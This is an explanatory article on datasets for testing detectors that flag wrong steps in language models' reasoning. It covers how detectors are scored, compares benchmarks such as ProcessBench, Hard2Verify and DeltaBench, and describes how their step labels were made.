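# Datasets for detecting errors in model reasoning: why there are few, and what they let us compare

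## What a reasoning defect detector does and how it is scored

A reasoning defect detector reads a language model's step-by-step reasoning and marks the steps that are wrong. Developers use detectors to filter flawed examples out of training data, to provide a reward signal during training, and to give a model feedback for another attempt at a problem. Testing a detector requires reasoning in which someone has already identified the wrong steps. Research groups have published little of this data, especially for long reasoning by strong models, which limits which claims about detectors we can trust.

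A detector reads a reasoning trace. This can be raw working, which is everything a model writes while it tries ideas, drops some and checks others, or a solution the model writes up for a reader. Raw working tends to be much longer. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) per trace for one open model's raw working on competition mathematics, and about 2,000 for a set of written-up olympiad solutions.

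A step is one segment of a trace, usually a paragraph that ends at a blank line. A reasoning defect, or error, is a step that is false, does not follow, or lacks the justification the task demands. Research groups differ a good deal in how much justification they demand. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) grades olympiad solutions as strictly as a competition jury would, so a step that relies on an unproved claim is an error even if the claim is true. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which labels physics solutions, accepts a plausible claim without proof and marks a step as an error only when it asserts something false.

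### Why checking the answer is not enough

Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the solutions of x² − 6x + 8 = 0, and a model writes this solution:

- Step 0: To find the solutions, factor the left-hand side.
- Step 1: x² − 6x + 8 = (x − 1)(x − 5).
- Step 2: So the solutions are x = 1 and x = 5.
- Step 3: Their sum is 1 + 5 = 6.

The final answer, 6, is right, but step 1 is wrong because (x − 1)(x − 5) expands to x² − 6x + 5. The true solutions are 2 and 4. They also add up to 6 because the sum depends only on the coefficient of x, which the faulty factoring happened to preserve. A program that compares the final answer with an answer key would pass this trace.

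Traces that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions by open models of that year. Among solutions with a right final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level problems. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 written-up physics solutions by newer models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step, though the lead author had to settle the label himself for 16 of those 24. The two results don't establish a trend, because the subject and the labelling rules differ. The evidence is weaker still for raw working. Wang and colleagues' detector flagged something in about a third of one model's right-answer traces, but nobody checked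 those flags against human labels.

In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still ended in the right answer. In one of its two case studies of how this happens, the model used a memorised fact instead of the text, and the fact happened to match the answer key. In the other, the model corrected its mistake later in the trace, but the faulty steps remained.

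Giving a detector the correct answer does not solve this. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in reasoning traces with and without the correct answer. When a trace's own answer was wrong, providing the correct one raised the share of flawed traces that the models flagged by 30 percentage points. When the trace's answer was right but its reasoning was flawed, the share fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), so there is no sign that the correct answer helped. This second group is small, but a detector has to check the reasoning itself to find the flaws in it.

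### The main types of detector

A process reward model is a model trained to give each step a numerical score. In the basic design, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, the score of step t is

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t)),

where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the output of a neural network, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 on steps labelled right and towards 0 on steps labelled wrong. A generative process reward model first writes a critique of the step and then scores it, often by comparing the probability it gives to the word "yes" with the probability it gives to "no". Either way the output is a number, and somebody has to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong.

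A critic is a general language model prompted to look for errors. It needs no special training and usually no threshold. Depending on the prompt, it can output the number of the first wrong step, a yes or no for every step, or a list of written findings. Wang and colleagues use findings, each with the steps concerned, an explanation, a severity and a quotation from the trace. In one of their examples, a solution to an olympiad problem contains the claim that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. The critic cites step 3 and gives the simplest case as a counterexample, where the polynomial factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) and so has a root at −2. It rates the defect fatal because the rest of the argument depends on the claim.

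The explanations help somewhat when a model tries to correct its answers. Wang and colleagues sent 877 flagged traces back to the model that wrote them. It reached the right answer in 71.2% of retries when it got only the locations of the suspected errors, and in 76.2% when it also got their descriptions and severities. The test covered one model and one competition, and did not check whether each description was true.

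A panel combines several critics, or several runs of the same critic. In *Reasoning Jury*, each member first reads the trace independently and lists defects. Then either a single model reads the trace and all the lists and issues a merged verdict, or the members argue over several turns under a moderator model that sees their discussion but not the problem or the trace. Other methods use less compute, such as counting every step that any member flagged as an error, or only the steps that a majority flagged. Majority voting did badly in Wang and colleagues' tests because members seldom cited exactly the same step, so many real errors didn't get a majority.

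### The tasks and their labels

A step label is a dataset's reference judgement of whether a step is right or wrong. A record consists of one problem, one trace and its labels. The form of the labels depends on the detector's task.

In the first-error task, the detector identifies the earliest wrong step or reports that there is none. Zheng and colleagues set the labeling convention in *ProcessBench*. Steps are numbered from 0, and the label is the index of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. One of their records asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its label is 2 because the first error is in the solution's third paragraph, which claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ) and so loses a minus sign. For the quadratic above, the label would be 1.

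The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to judge. If a step gives x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still produce wrong values. A step that is wrong only because it builds on an earlier wrong step is a propagated error, and people disagree on whether to count it.

In the every-step task, the detector judges each step against a right or wrong label, so the task needs a rule for steps that rely on an earlier error. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues count these propagated errors as wrong. The labels for the quadratic are therefore right, wrong, wrong, wrong. The sum 1 + 5 = 6 is correct arithmetic, but the step is wrong because it adds two numbers that are not solutions. Hard2Verify has 1,860 step labels across 200 traces, and 780 of the labels are "wrong".

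In the whole-response task, the detector only has to decide whether the trace contains any error. Pandit and colleagues label a response wrong if any of its steps is labeled wrong. This task is more forgiving than judging each step or finding the first error. A detector that flagged only step 3 of the quadratic would be correct on the whole response, correct on two of the four steps, and wrong about the first error.

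### Scores, with a worked example

Take 100 steps, of which 40 are wrong. A detector flags 30 steps, and 24 of those really are wrong.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Right steps | 6 | 54 | 60 |

All the usual scores come from these four counts. The next table gives the scores for this detector and for three useless ones: one that flags nothing, one that flags each step on a coin toss (taking the average result), and one that flags everything.

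| Score (%) | Definition | Example detector | Flags nothing | Coin toss | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all steps judged correctly | 78 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Recall | share of wrong steps flagged | 60 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Specificity | share of right steps passed | 90 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Precision | share of flags that fall on wrong steps | 80 | undefined | 40 | 40 |
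| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 69 | 0 | 44 | 57 |
| Balanced accuracy | ordinary mean of recall and specificity | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Balanced F1 | harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 72 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab / (a + b), so the example detector's balanced F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number and is zero if either number is zero, which is why a detector that flags nothing gets a balanced F1 of 0 despite its 60% accuracy.

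Some real detectors behave much like that one. On the first-error task with competition problems, Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, was correct on 93.3% of the clean solutions but only 13.0% of the flawed ones. The ordinary mean of those figures is 53%, and the harmonic mean is 22.8%. Pandit and colleagues saw the same pattern on harder problems, where weaker critics passed nearly every step.

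Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the share of steps that are wrong. Suppose the example detector keeps its 60% recall and 90% specificity, but only 10 of the 100 steps are wrong. It then flags 6 wrong steps and 9 correct ones, so precision drops from 80% to 40% and F1 from 69% to 48%, while balanced F1 stays at 72%. An F1 score from one dataset therefore does not apply to another with a different share of errors. Even on a single dataset, the choice between F1 and balanced F1 can change which method ranks first.

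### Same names, different numbers

Papers differ on which kind of step counts as "positive", the class that precision, recall and F1 describe. Wang and colleagues treat wrong steps as positive, as the tables above do. Pandit and colleagues treat right steps as positive, so their "true positive rate" is the specificity in the tables. Under their convention, the same outputs from the example detector would give a recall of 90%, a precision of 77% (54 of the 70 steps it passed were right) and an F1 of 83% instead of 69%. Balanced accuracy and balanced F1 are the same under both conventions.

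The label "F1" is also confusing because papers use it for different quantities. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues use it for the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed traces and accuracy on clean ones. Pandit and colleagues note that their balanced F1 is the same quantity, and they chose the longer name to avoid confusion. In *PRMBench*, a dataset with a label on every step, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use "negative F1" for the score on wrong steps and add a combined figure, PRMScore. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes PRMScore as the ordinary mean of two F1 scores. If those are the F1 on wrong steps and the F1 on right steps, the example detector would get a PRMScore of 76, which is close to its balanced F1 of 72 but measures something else.

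Random guessing scores 50 when the detector answers yes or no, but it scores much lower in the first-error task, where a detector gets credit on a flawed trace only if it names exactly the right step. On ten-step traces, a guesser that answers −1 half the time and otherwise picks a step at random is correct on 50% of clean traces and 5% of flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of about 9. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless use 50 as the guessing level for this task too, and say that a process reward model with a score of 37 is well below chance. That score is poor, but much better than guessing.

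A score also means little unless the task is named. On the same 200 traces, Pandit and colleagues measured GPT-5's balanced F1 at 89.5 for judging whole responses, 85.8 for judging every step, and 69.7 for finding the first error.

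## Which datasets have been published and which kinds are missing

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Amazon wrote that there are "very few available datasets" for testing reasoning defect detectors. They ran most of their experiments on Hard2Verify and a few on DeltaBench, which has 1,236 records from science, coding and general reasoning and costs more to use because it is larger.

Research groups have described more than twenty datasets that locate errors in written reasoning, about half of which appeared in 2026, so Wang and colleagues' claim is wrong as a plain count. They discuss one of these datasets, ProcessBench, but chose not to use it because its traces are short. Its solutions average 264 tokens on grade-school problems and about 760 on olympiad-level ones, against 2,008 in Hard2Verify. Wang and colleagues also point out that its problems come from old public test sets, which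 models may have seen in training. Their claim is therefore better read as being about long, hard, recent reasoning, and testing it means looking at what each dataset contains.

### Datasets of written reasoning

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the largest dataset and one of the oldest. *C2-Faith* (2026) describes it as 800,000 human labels on the steps of models' solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection. A label is +1 for a step that is right and moves the solution forward, 0 for a neutral step, and −1 for a wrong one. The models that wrote the solutions are now several generations old.

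BIG-Bench Mistake, from the same year, has 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting a list of words. The labels give the position of the first mistake, if there is one. Researchers still use the dataset, but it no longer isolates error detection very well. In the experiments for *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), strong reasoning models often solved the task themselves instead of looking for the error, probably because the tasks are so easy. The researchers had to add an instruction to identify wrong steps only.

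MR-GSM8K, MR-MATH and MR-Ben followed in 2023 and 2024. Pandit and colleagues, comparing earlier benchmarks with their own, rate the questions in all three as easy and the models that wrote the solutions as weak. MR-Ben is still of interest because many of its questions come from subjects other than mathematics. ProcessBench has harder problems, with solutions from somewhat better models, and Hard2Verify has recent olympiad problems, with solutions from three leading models of mid-2025. Pandit and colleagues report that the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify on the same first-error task. Harder problems probably explain only part of the drop, since Hard2Verify also counts an unjustified claim as an error.

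Several groups moved beyond this in 2026. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models to science and logic questions. The science questions cover physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, and the logic questions cover deduction, analogy and three other kinds of inference. Three people marked the first wrong step in each solution and classified the error. The types of error differ greatly between fields. Miscalculations make up 47% of the errors in chemistry, while logical errors make up more than 80% in every logic subfield. A detector that is good mainly at checking arithmetic could therefore do well on the chemistry questions and badly on the logic questions.

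Other new datasets consist of mathematical proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) introduces ProofLoc, for which mathematicians marked the earliest step that breaks each proof. ProofLoc came out in August 2026, but its proofs are by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts marked the first fatal error, which invalidates the whole argument, and any earlier errors that a small correction could fix. They did not have to mark anything after the fatal error, so the labels cover more than the first-error task requires but not every step.

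*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has the dataset with the hardest material, FirstProofGradingBench. It consists of 16 attempts by three AI systems to prove research-level results. The researchers dropped a fourth system because each of its proofs contained so many errors. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and they reported 24 distinct errors in 13 of the 16. With only 24 errors, each one that a detector misses lowers its recall by about four percentage points.

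All of these datasets contain natural errors, which a model made unprompted while solving a problem. Other groups insert an error into a correct trace, so they already know where it is. PRMBench and MWP-MISTAKE contain such injected errors in mathematics. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same for medicine. It pairs 6,500 correct chains of reasoning with 6,500 corrupted versions, and 86 physicians helped review them. In one corrupted chain, step 5 includes an invented laboratory result. Steps 8 and 9 rely on it, but the chain still ends in the correct diagnosis.

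Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningLens*, had GPT-5.4 inject errors into long, raw reasoning traces and kept the 130 that passed a manual review. The resulting dataset, LensBench, mixes reasoning defects with other problems, since two of its five categories are overthinking (which includes needless repetition) and safety (which includes harmful content). This mixture affects the overall score. With its best underlying model, their detector had an F1 of 82.3 overall and 98.5 on safety, but only 60.3 on logical errors.

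A model can also do the labelling. For *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 labelled every step of roughly 8,200 traces, about 200,000 steps in all, which is more than experts could realistically label. It marked between 14% and 39% of the steps as hallucinated, depending on which model wrote the traces. But a detector's score on this dataset measures how closely the detector agrees with Claude, and a detector built on a similar model could share Claude's mistakes.

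The table compares twelve of these datasets.

| Dataset | Field | Size | Traces | Errors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (2023) | Competition mathematics | 800,000 step labels | Solutions by OpenAI models | Natural | Human, each step up to the first error |
| BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) | Simple symbolic tasks | 2,186 traces | Short solutions by PaLM 2 | Natural | Mostly human, first error |
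| MR-Ben (2024) | Science, logic, code and others | 5,975 questions | Solutions by weak models | Natural | Human, first error |
| ProcessBench (2024) | Mathematics | 3,400 traces | Solutions by 12 open models, about 7 steps | Natural | Expert, first error |
| PRMBench (2025) | Mathematics | 6,216 questions | Edited solutions, about 13 steps | Injected | Model-made with human checks, every step |
| DeltaBench (2025) | Mathematics, science, code, general | 1,236 traces | Long raw working by early reasoning models | Natural | Human, by section |
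| Hard2Verify (2025) | Olympiad mathematics | 200 traces | Written-up solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, about 9 steps | Natural | Expert, every step |
| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* (2026) | Question answering | About 8,200 traces | Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek traces, 18 to 32 steps | Natural | Claude 4.5, every step |
| MedPRMBench (2026) | Medicine | 13,000 traces, half of them corrupted | Expert-written or generated, about 10 steps | Injected | Model-made with physician review, every step |
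| LSR-Ben (2026) | Science and logic | 3,595 traces | Solutions by 15 models, about 14 steps | Natural | Human, first error |
| FirstProofGradingBench (2026) | Research mathematics | 16 proofs | Proofs by three AI systems | Natural | Referees' descriptions of each error |
| LensBench (2026) | Mixed | 130 traces | Long raw working | Injected | Model-made with manual review, by type and place |

Most of this data is easy to get. Hard2Verify, LensBench and the MedPRMBench test set are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake have public code repositories. Sun and colleagues supply LSR-Ben as supplementary material to their paper.

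Some of the datasets are built from others, so counting them overstates how much independent material there is. PRMBench and *C2-Faith* both take their correct solutions from PRM800K. *C2-Faith* starts from 450 chains in which every step has the label +1. In one version the researchers replaced a middle step with one that doesn't follow from the steps before it, and in another they deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps. A detector trained on PRM800K may have seen the original text of many traces in both datasets.

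### Related datasets and whether they test the same skill

Many other datasets label faulty steps but require more than checking an argument. Some also require interpreting images. ErrorRadar contains school mathematics problems with pictures, and its errors come from real pupils, so a detector's score on it may not carry over to errors that models make. MPBench also covers errors in reasoning about images. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) provides pairs of responses to questions about images. Both responses reach the right answer, but one contains an injected error, and the model being tested has to choose the other. This tests whether a model can look past a correct answer, but not whether it can identify the wrong step, and choosing between two responses is easier than judging one alone.

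*MAMath-Bench* (2026) shows that detection depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Its multimodal mathematics problems come with five kinds of planted flaw: wrong, repeated, redundant, missing and swapped steps. Several systems detected wrong and repeated steps very reliably, but none detected more than about a third of the redundant steps, and most had close to zero accuracy on swapped ones. A defect detector needs to find wrong steps, and also missing steps where the task demands a full justification. A redundant step may be true, so a score averaged over all five kinds partly measures something other than the ability to find defects.

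In audio, *AudioProcessBench* (2026) is larger than most of the text datasets, with 3,872 traces from six models and a label on each of 23,497 steps. About 41% of the steps are wrong. It uses the same format as the every-step task, but the first errors cluster around steps 2 and 3, and errors in early steps are mostly about which sounds are present and what they are like. A detector can't check those steps without the recording. A low score could mean the detector reasons badly or fails to recognise the sounds.

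Tool use raises a similar problem. ToolPRMBench covers steps in which a model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine. Whether a call is a mistake depends on what the tool does and what it has already returned, which may not be clear from the reasoning text alone. Traces of code execution, in which a model writes out the value of each variable as a program runs, are easier to label. Running the real program shows which values are wrong, so every step can be labeled reliably and with little effort. But all the errors are wrong values, so the data can't be used to test whether a detector notices a gap in an argument.

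Datasets of agent runs are even less directly about reasoning errors. An agent is a model that acts over several rounds, and the usual task is to find the step that caused its run to fail. Who&When labels the agent in a team that was responsible for a failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred. TRAIL marks errors throughout a run, including faulty tool calls. To find the decisive step, a detector has to know what the agent observed and what it could have done instead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines a benchmark of this type with 311 labelled error steps. In one record, the agent reasons that it has already checked the drawers and found the book, so it can move on to placing it. This reasoning is wrong only if the agent's earlier actions don't support it.

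The same audit found an artefact in the data. In 53 records the error is that the agent repeats itself, and in 46 of them the reasoning at the labelled step begins with the words "Repetitive loop". A detector could find those 46 steps by searching for the phrase. The language models that judged the runs did worse on the 53 records than on the others, so the phrase did not inflate their scores, but a detector trained on such data might learn to rely on it.

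Some text datasets also test whether a detector can tell if a supplied text supports a reasoning step. REVEAL, from 2024, has several labels for each step in models' answers to general-knowledge questions, including whether an evidence passage supports the step and whether the step follows logically from earlier ones. Only the logic label directly matches the every-step task. GRACE's labels concern faithfulness to a supplied text. In both datasets, a step can be true and still lack support in the text. Both are useful for testing detectors when a model must work from documents.

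*ARBOR* (2026) looks for failures in long reasoning traces, such as repeating earlier work or abandoning a line of thought. Four annotators reached a decision on 176 flagged steps and confirmed 110 of them. They could not decide from the text on 11 other possible cases of abandonment. These failures waste effort, but the steps are not necessarily false or unjustified, so a good defect detector would correctly accept many of them.

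### Different names for the same task

These datasets seem scarce partly because research groups use different names for the same task. Wang and colleagues look for "reasoning defects". Other groups call these "process errors", "mistakes" or "hallucinations", and call the task "critique", "verification", "proof grading" or "failure attribution". Searching for any one of these terms finds only some of the datasets. Names can also mislead. Sun and colleagues point out that CriticBench, which sounds like a test for critics, has no labels on individual steps.

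Researchers seem to miss each other's work. Sun and colleagues justify their dataset by saying that existing benchmarks for process reward models are all mathematical, but they don't cite MR-Ben or DeltaBench, which both cover other fields. The comparison by Pandit and colleagues also omits DeltaBench, although part of that dataset is mathematics. The new datasets aren't redundant, since LSR-Ben has newer models and a more even spread of subjects than MR-Ben. But we should be careful with claims that a dataset is the first of its kind.

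Separate efforts also produce scores that no one can compare. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tests a detector on 225 medical traces with injected errors and the 225 originals. The researchers built this set themselves, perhaps for good reasons, although MedPRMBench had appeared five months before their paper and has almost thirty times as many traces. Their results can't be compared with those from MedPRMBench because the traces, the errors and the task all differ.

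### What is still missing

Whether there are enough datasets depends on what someone wants to test. Anyone comparing detectors on the first error in a short mathematical solution has thousands of labelled traces. The situation is very different for a detector meant to check the reasoning of current models as they work. An ideal test set for it would meet five conditions:

- The errors are natural.
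- Strong, recent models wrote the traces.
- The traces are long raw working.
- Experts labelled every step.
- The problems go beyond mathematics.

No dataset in the table meets all five conditions. Hard2Verify meets those on natural errors, strong models and expert labels, if models from mid-2025 still count as recent. But it contains only mathematics, and its traces are exam-style solutions. The prompt told the models to set out their proofs in steps, so the text is much tidier than a model's own working.

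DeltaBench has natural errors and raw working, and it covers several fields. However, its models date from early 2025 or before, and its labels are coarse. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that the labels apply to sections rather than single steps and leave out errors that the model later corrected. A detector that flags a corrected error is therefore penalised for a false alarm, even though the statement it flagged is false. The paper also reports a lack of finely labelled data and provides new labels for 2,030 individual sentences. That is slightly more than the number of steps in Hard2Verify, but the sentences are much shorter than those steps.

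Wang and colleagues therefore chose the two datasets closest to the ideal. Hard2Verify tests whether a detector finds individual wrong steps by strong models, and DeltaBench tests whether it can handle raw working, but neither tests both at once. A detector that does well on each might still fail on the raw working of a strong model, where wrong turns that the model later drops appear alongside errors that carry through to the answer.

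Apart from DeltaBench, only two datasets in the table contain long, unpolished reasoning, and neither combines natural errors with human labels. LensBench has injected errors, and Claude made the labels for *Streaming Hallucination Detection*. Zhang and colleagues say they injected errors because natural ones in long traces are very unevenly spread over the types they wanted to study. They also used GPT-5.4 to remove traces that already contained errors, but any errors it missed remain unlabeled, and a detector would lose points for correctly flagging them.

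Datasets with many models don't fully solve the problem of dated traces either. LSR-Ben, by Sun and colleagues, includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models available when it came out in 2025. Their breakdown by model adds up to only 103 flawed traces from Claude out of 1,763, compared with 152 from Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A detector's overall score on LSR-Ben therefore depends mostly on errors by weaker models. The researchers could report results for each model separately, but the figures for Claude would be rough because its flawed traces are few and spread over eight of the nine subfields.

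The physics set by Yeadon and colleagues has natural errors by strong models from 2026 and covers a field other than mathematics, but it is small, and its solutions are again written for a reader.

The lack of data outside mathematics matters because detectors seem to do worse in other subjects. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.4 on ProcessBench and averaged 63.8 over the nine subfields of LSR-Ben. The best process reward model scored 78.3 and 37.4. Not all of this gap is due to the subject, since the LSR-Ben traces are about twice as long and come from different models. In MedPRMBench, process reward models trained on mathematics also missed most of the clinical errors. But a model trained on the medical data, with no further training, beat six of nine mathematics-trained models on ProcessBench and six of nine on PRMBench. Skill at finding errors may transfer better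 from medicine to mathematics than the reverse, but the medical errors are injected, and the model may have partly learned how injected errors look. PRMBench also has injected errors and ProcessBench doesn't, so the ProcessBench result is more convincing.

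## Labelling real model errors by hand and why few groups do it

Having experts label natural errors is expensive, and published accounts of the process explain much of the shortage of datasets. PRM800K, MR-GSM8K, MR-Ben, ProcessBench, DeltaBench and Hard2Verify cover the main approaches. In roughly this order, each team picked problems, had models solve them, cut the traces into steps, wrote rules for what counts as wrong, and had people apply the rules. But the teams handled each stage differently, which affects what a detector's score means.

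### Choosing problems and generating traces

Most teams took their problems from public test sets, which come with answers. PRM800K uses MATH. ProcessBench also uses MATH, along with the grade-school set GSM8K and two olympiad-level sets. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses GSM8K questions in three forms. Some are unchanged, some ask for a computer program as the solution, and some give the answer and hide one of the inputs. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws on three other public sets to cover science, medicine, logic and programming as well as mathematics.

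Pandit and colleagues wanted recent, very hard problems for Hard2Verify, so they collected 80 from ten olympiad-level contests, leaving out any that needed a picture. Thirty-nine of them come from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which list candidate problems and become public a year after the contest. About 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions, mostly ones that ask for a proof, so a detector can't judge them by recalling a short final answer from its training data.

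The next choice is which models write the traces and how many traces should be flawed. The MR-GSM8K team used one small model, MetaMath-7B, and aimed for about half its final answers to be right. MR-Ben has solutions by three commercial models from early 2024, and the share that is correct varies by subject, with 16.2% in mathematics and 59.6% in biology. ProcessBench has solutions by twelve open models, and for each part Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

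Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for one solution to each problem, without web search or code. That would give 240 solutions, of which they kept 200 after removing those with a few long, dense steps or garbled output. The remaining solutions are probably somewhat easier to read and label than what the models usually write.

DeltaBench is the only one of the six that contains long, raw reasoning traces. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected problems from public datasets, exams and websites, and had 17,510 after removing near-duplicates. They estimated each problem's difficulty from how often six models solved it, then sampled evenly across difficulty levels and subject categories. The traces come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The paper describes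 all three as open-source, but Google hasn't released Gemini's weights.

He and colleagues then checked the final answers automatically, running the code for programming problems and using language models or fixed rules for the rest. About 5,700 of some 16,100 traces failed, and the team selected traces for annotators from among these. This saves expert time, since nearly every trace contains an error. But it also means we can learn little from DeltaBench about how a detector handles raw working that is free of errors, or flawed working that reaches the right answer.

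### Cutting traces into steps

MR-GSM8K split the solutions into steps at line breaks. MR-Ben prompted the models to number their steps, except in programming, where each line of code counts as a step. Programming solutions therefore average 32.5 steps, while those in other subjects average five to seven.

Zheng and colleagues found that blank lines were too inconsistent to divide solutions into steps for ProcessBench. Some models put one after almost every sentence, and others wrote long paragraphs with several inferences in each. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, put new ones in without changing the words. It altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer changed.

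In Hard2Verify, the models that wrote the solutions also divided them into steps by putting a tag around each one. This is convenient, but the amount of reasoning in a step then depends on which model wrote it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps, so its solutions have more labels on average than those of the other two models.

A model's raw reasoning is harder to divide. Splitting the traces in DeltaBench (He et al.) at blank lines gives about 157 steps per trace, many of them trivial. DeltaBench used GPT-4 to group these steps into sections, each covering one sub-task such as planning the solution or checking a result, and divided any section longer than 50 steps again. The average trace has 16 sections. Annotators judged whole sections, but when they found an error they also recorded the step where it began, so the data locate errors a little more precisely than the section labels alone.

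### Deciding what counts as wrong

The ProcessBench instructions list four kinds of error: mathematical, logical, conceptual, and errors of completeness, such as a missing condition or justification. Beyond that, Zheng and colleagues told annotators to rely on their own expertise. They considered the categories too hard to apply consistently, so they did not ask annotators to name the type of each error.

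The Hard2Verify guidelines are more detailed. If a step uses a theorem, annotators must check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution applies it correctly. If a step says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must check that the argument carries over, and they pass the step if it does.

Omissions are harder to label because the missing reasoning has no step of its own. Suppose a proof about all real numbers handles the positive and negative cases separately, but the positive case covers only whole numbers. Under the guidelines, the annotator marks the step that concludes the positive case wrong, along with every step that depends on it. If the proof as a whole leaves out a case, the annotator marks the final step wrong. These conventions are sensible, but a detector could notice the gap, flag the step where the proof first divides into cases, and still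 be marked wrong on the location.

The two MR datasets define a wrong step as one after which the correct final answer can no longer be reached. Taken literally, this would not count the faulty factoring in the quadratic example as a wrong step, since that solution still ends in the right answer. But both teams also told annotators to look for flawed reasoning behind right answers, so they probably did not mean the definition that strictly. The definition would be a bigger problem for raw working, where a model can make a mistake, notice it and recover.

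DeltaBench's annotators mark errors and usefulness independently. A section is "useful" if it can help lead to the right answer, and an error if it contains any mistake. One of the paper's examples asks for the probability that lengths 1, x and y can form a triangle, with x and y chosen at random between 0 and 3. The model correctly lists the three conditions, then claims that x + y > 1 always holds in this range, which is false if x and y are both 0.2. The annotator marked this section both useful and wrong, and gave step 21 as the start of the error.

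On average, DeltaBench's annotators judged 27% of a trace's reasoning not useful. This reasoning can still be correct, so anyone using DeltaBench has to decide whether to count "unuseful" marks as errors. The annotators also recorded where the model changed strategy and whether it successfully reflected on its earlier work.

### Where the labelling stops

The datasets differ most importantly in how they treat steps after the first error. For ProcessBench, MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben, annotators had to find only the first wrong step. Zheng and colleagues chose this for ProcessBench because later steps are hard to judge, a point they credit to the team behind PRM800K, and because they wanted a simple task that both critics and process reward models could do. Stopping early presumably also saves time, since many of the errors they found are in the first few steps.

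In the second and larger phase of PRM800K, the complete solutions in the test set all end at the first wrong step, so a detector looking for the first error could do well by checking only the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore count just 90 solutions in PRM800K, all from the first phase, as test cases for the first-error task, although the dataset has 800,000 step labels.

Pandit and colleagues had their annotators label every step and count propagated errors as wrong, because a contest solution has to be correct throughout to earn full marks. Their guidelines explicitly forbid "error carried forward", a rule many school examiners use to give credit for valid work on a wrong value.

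Hard2Verify labels every step and counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier error, which makes the number of wrong steps hard to interpret. If a nine-step proof goes wrong at step 2 and every later step depends on that step, one mistake produces eight wrong labels. The 780 wrong steps in Hard2Verify therefore contain fewer than 780 separate mistakes, and the labels do not show how many. Annotators also have to decide whether each later step depends on the error, which gives them another chance to disagree.

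DeltaBench (He et al.) labels errors throughout each trace but gives no explicit rule for sections that build on an earlier error, so its error counts are hard to compare with those of Hard2Verify. We can find the first error in any dataset that labels every step, but we can't recover the later labels if the labelling stopped at the first error.

### Annotators and agreement

Each team used several people per trace, but they organised the work differently.

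| Dataset | Annotators | Checks on each trace | How the team handled disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GSM8K | Chosen through a trial labelling task | Two annotators, a second check of half the questions, and author checks of about 10% | A supervisor reviewed them |
| MR-Ben | At least a bachelor's degree, hired through an annotation company | Two annotators, a review by others, and senior checks of 10% | A quality controller decided |
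| ProcessBench | Doctoral-level mathematical expertise, with an entry exam | Three to five annotators | Discarded the solution unless three agreed |
| DeltaBench | Master's and doctoral graduates in several subjects | Three annotators, two reviewers and spot checks | Voting and revision |
| Hard2Verify | 52 people, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | One round of labelling and three of review | Reviewers resolved them |

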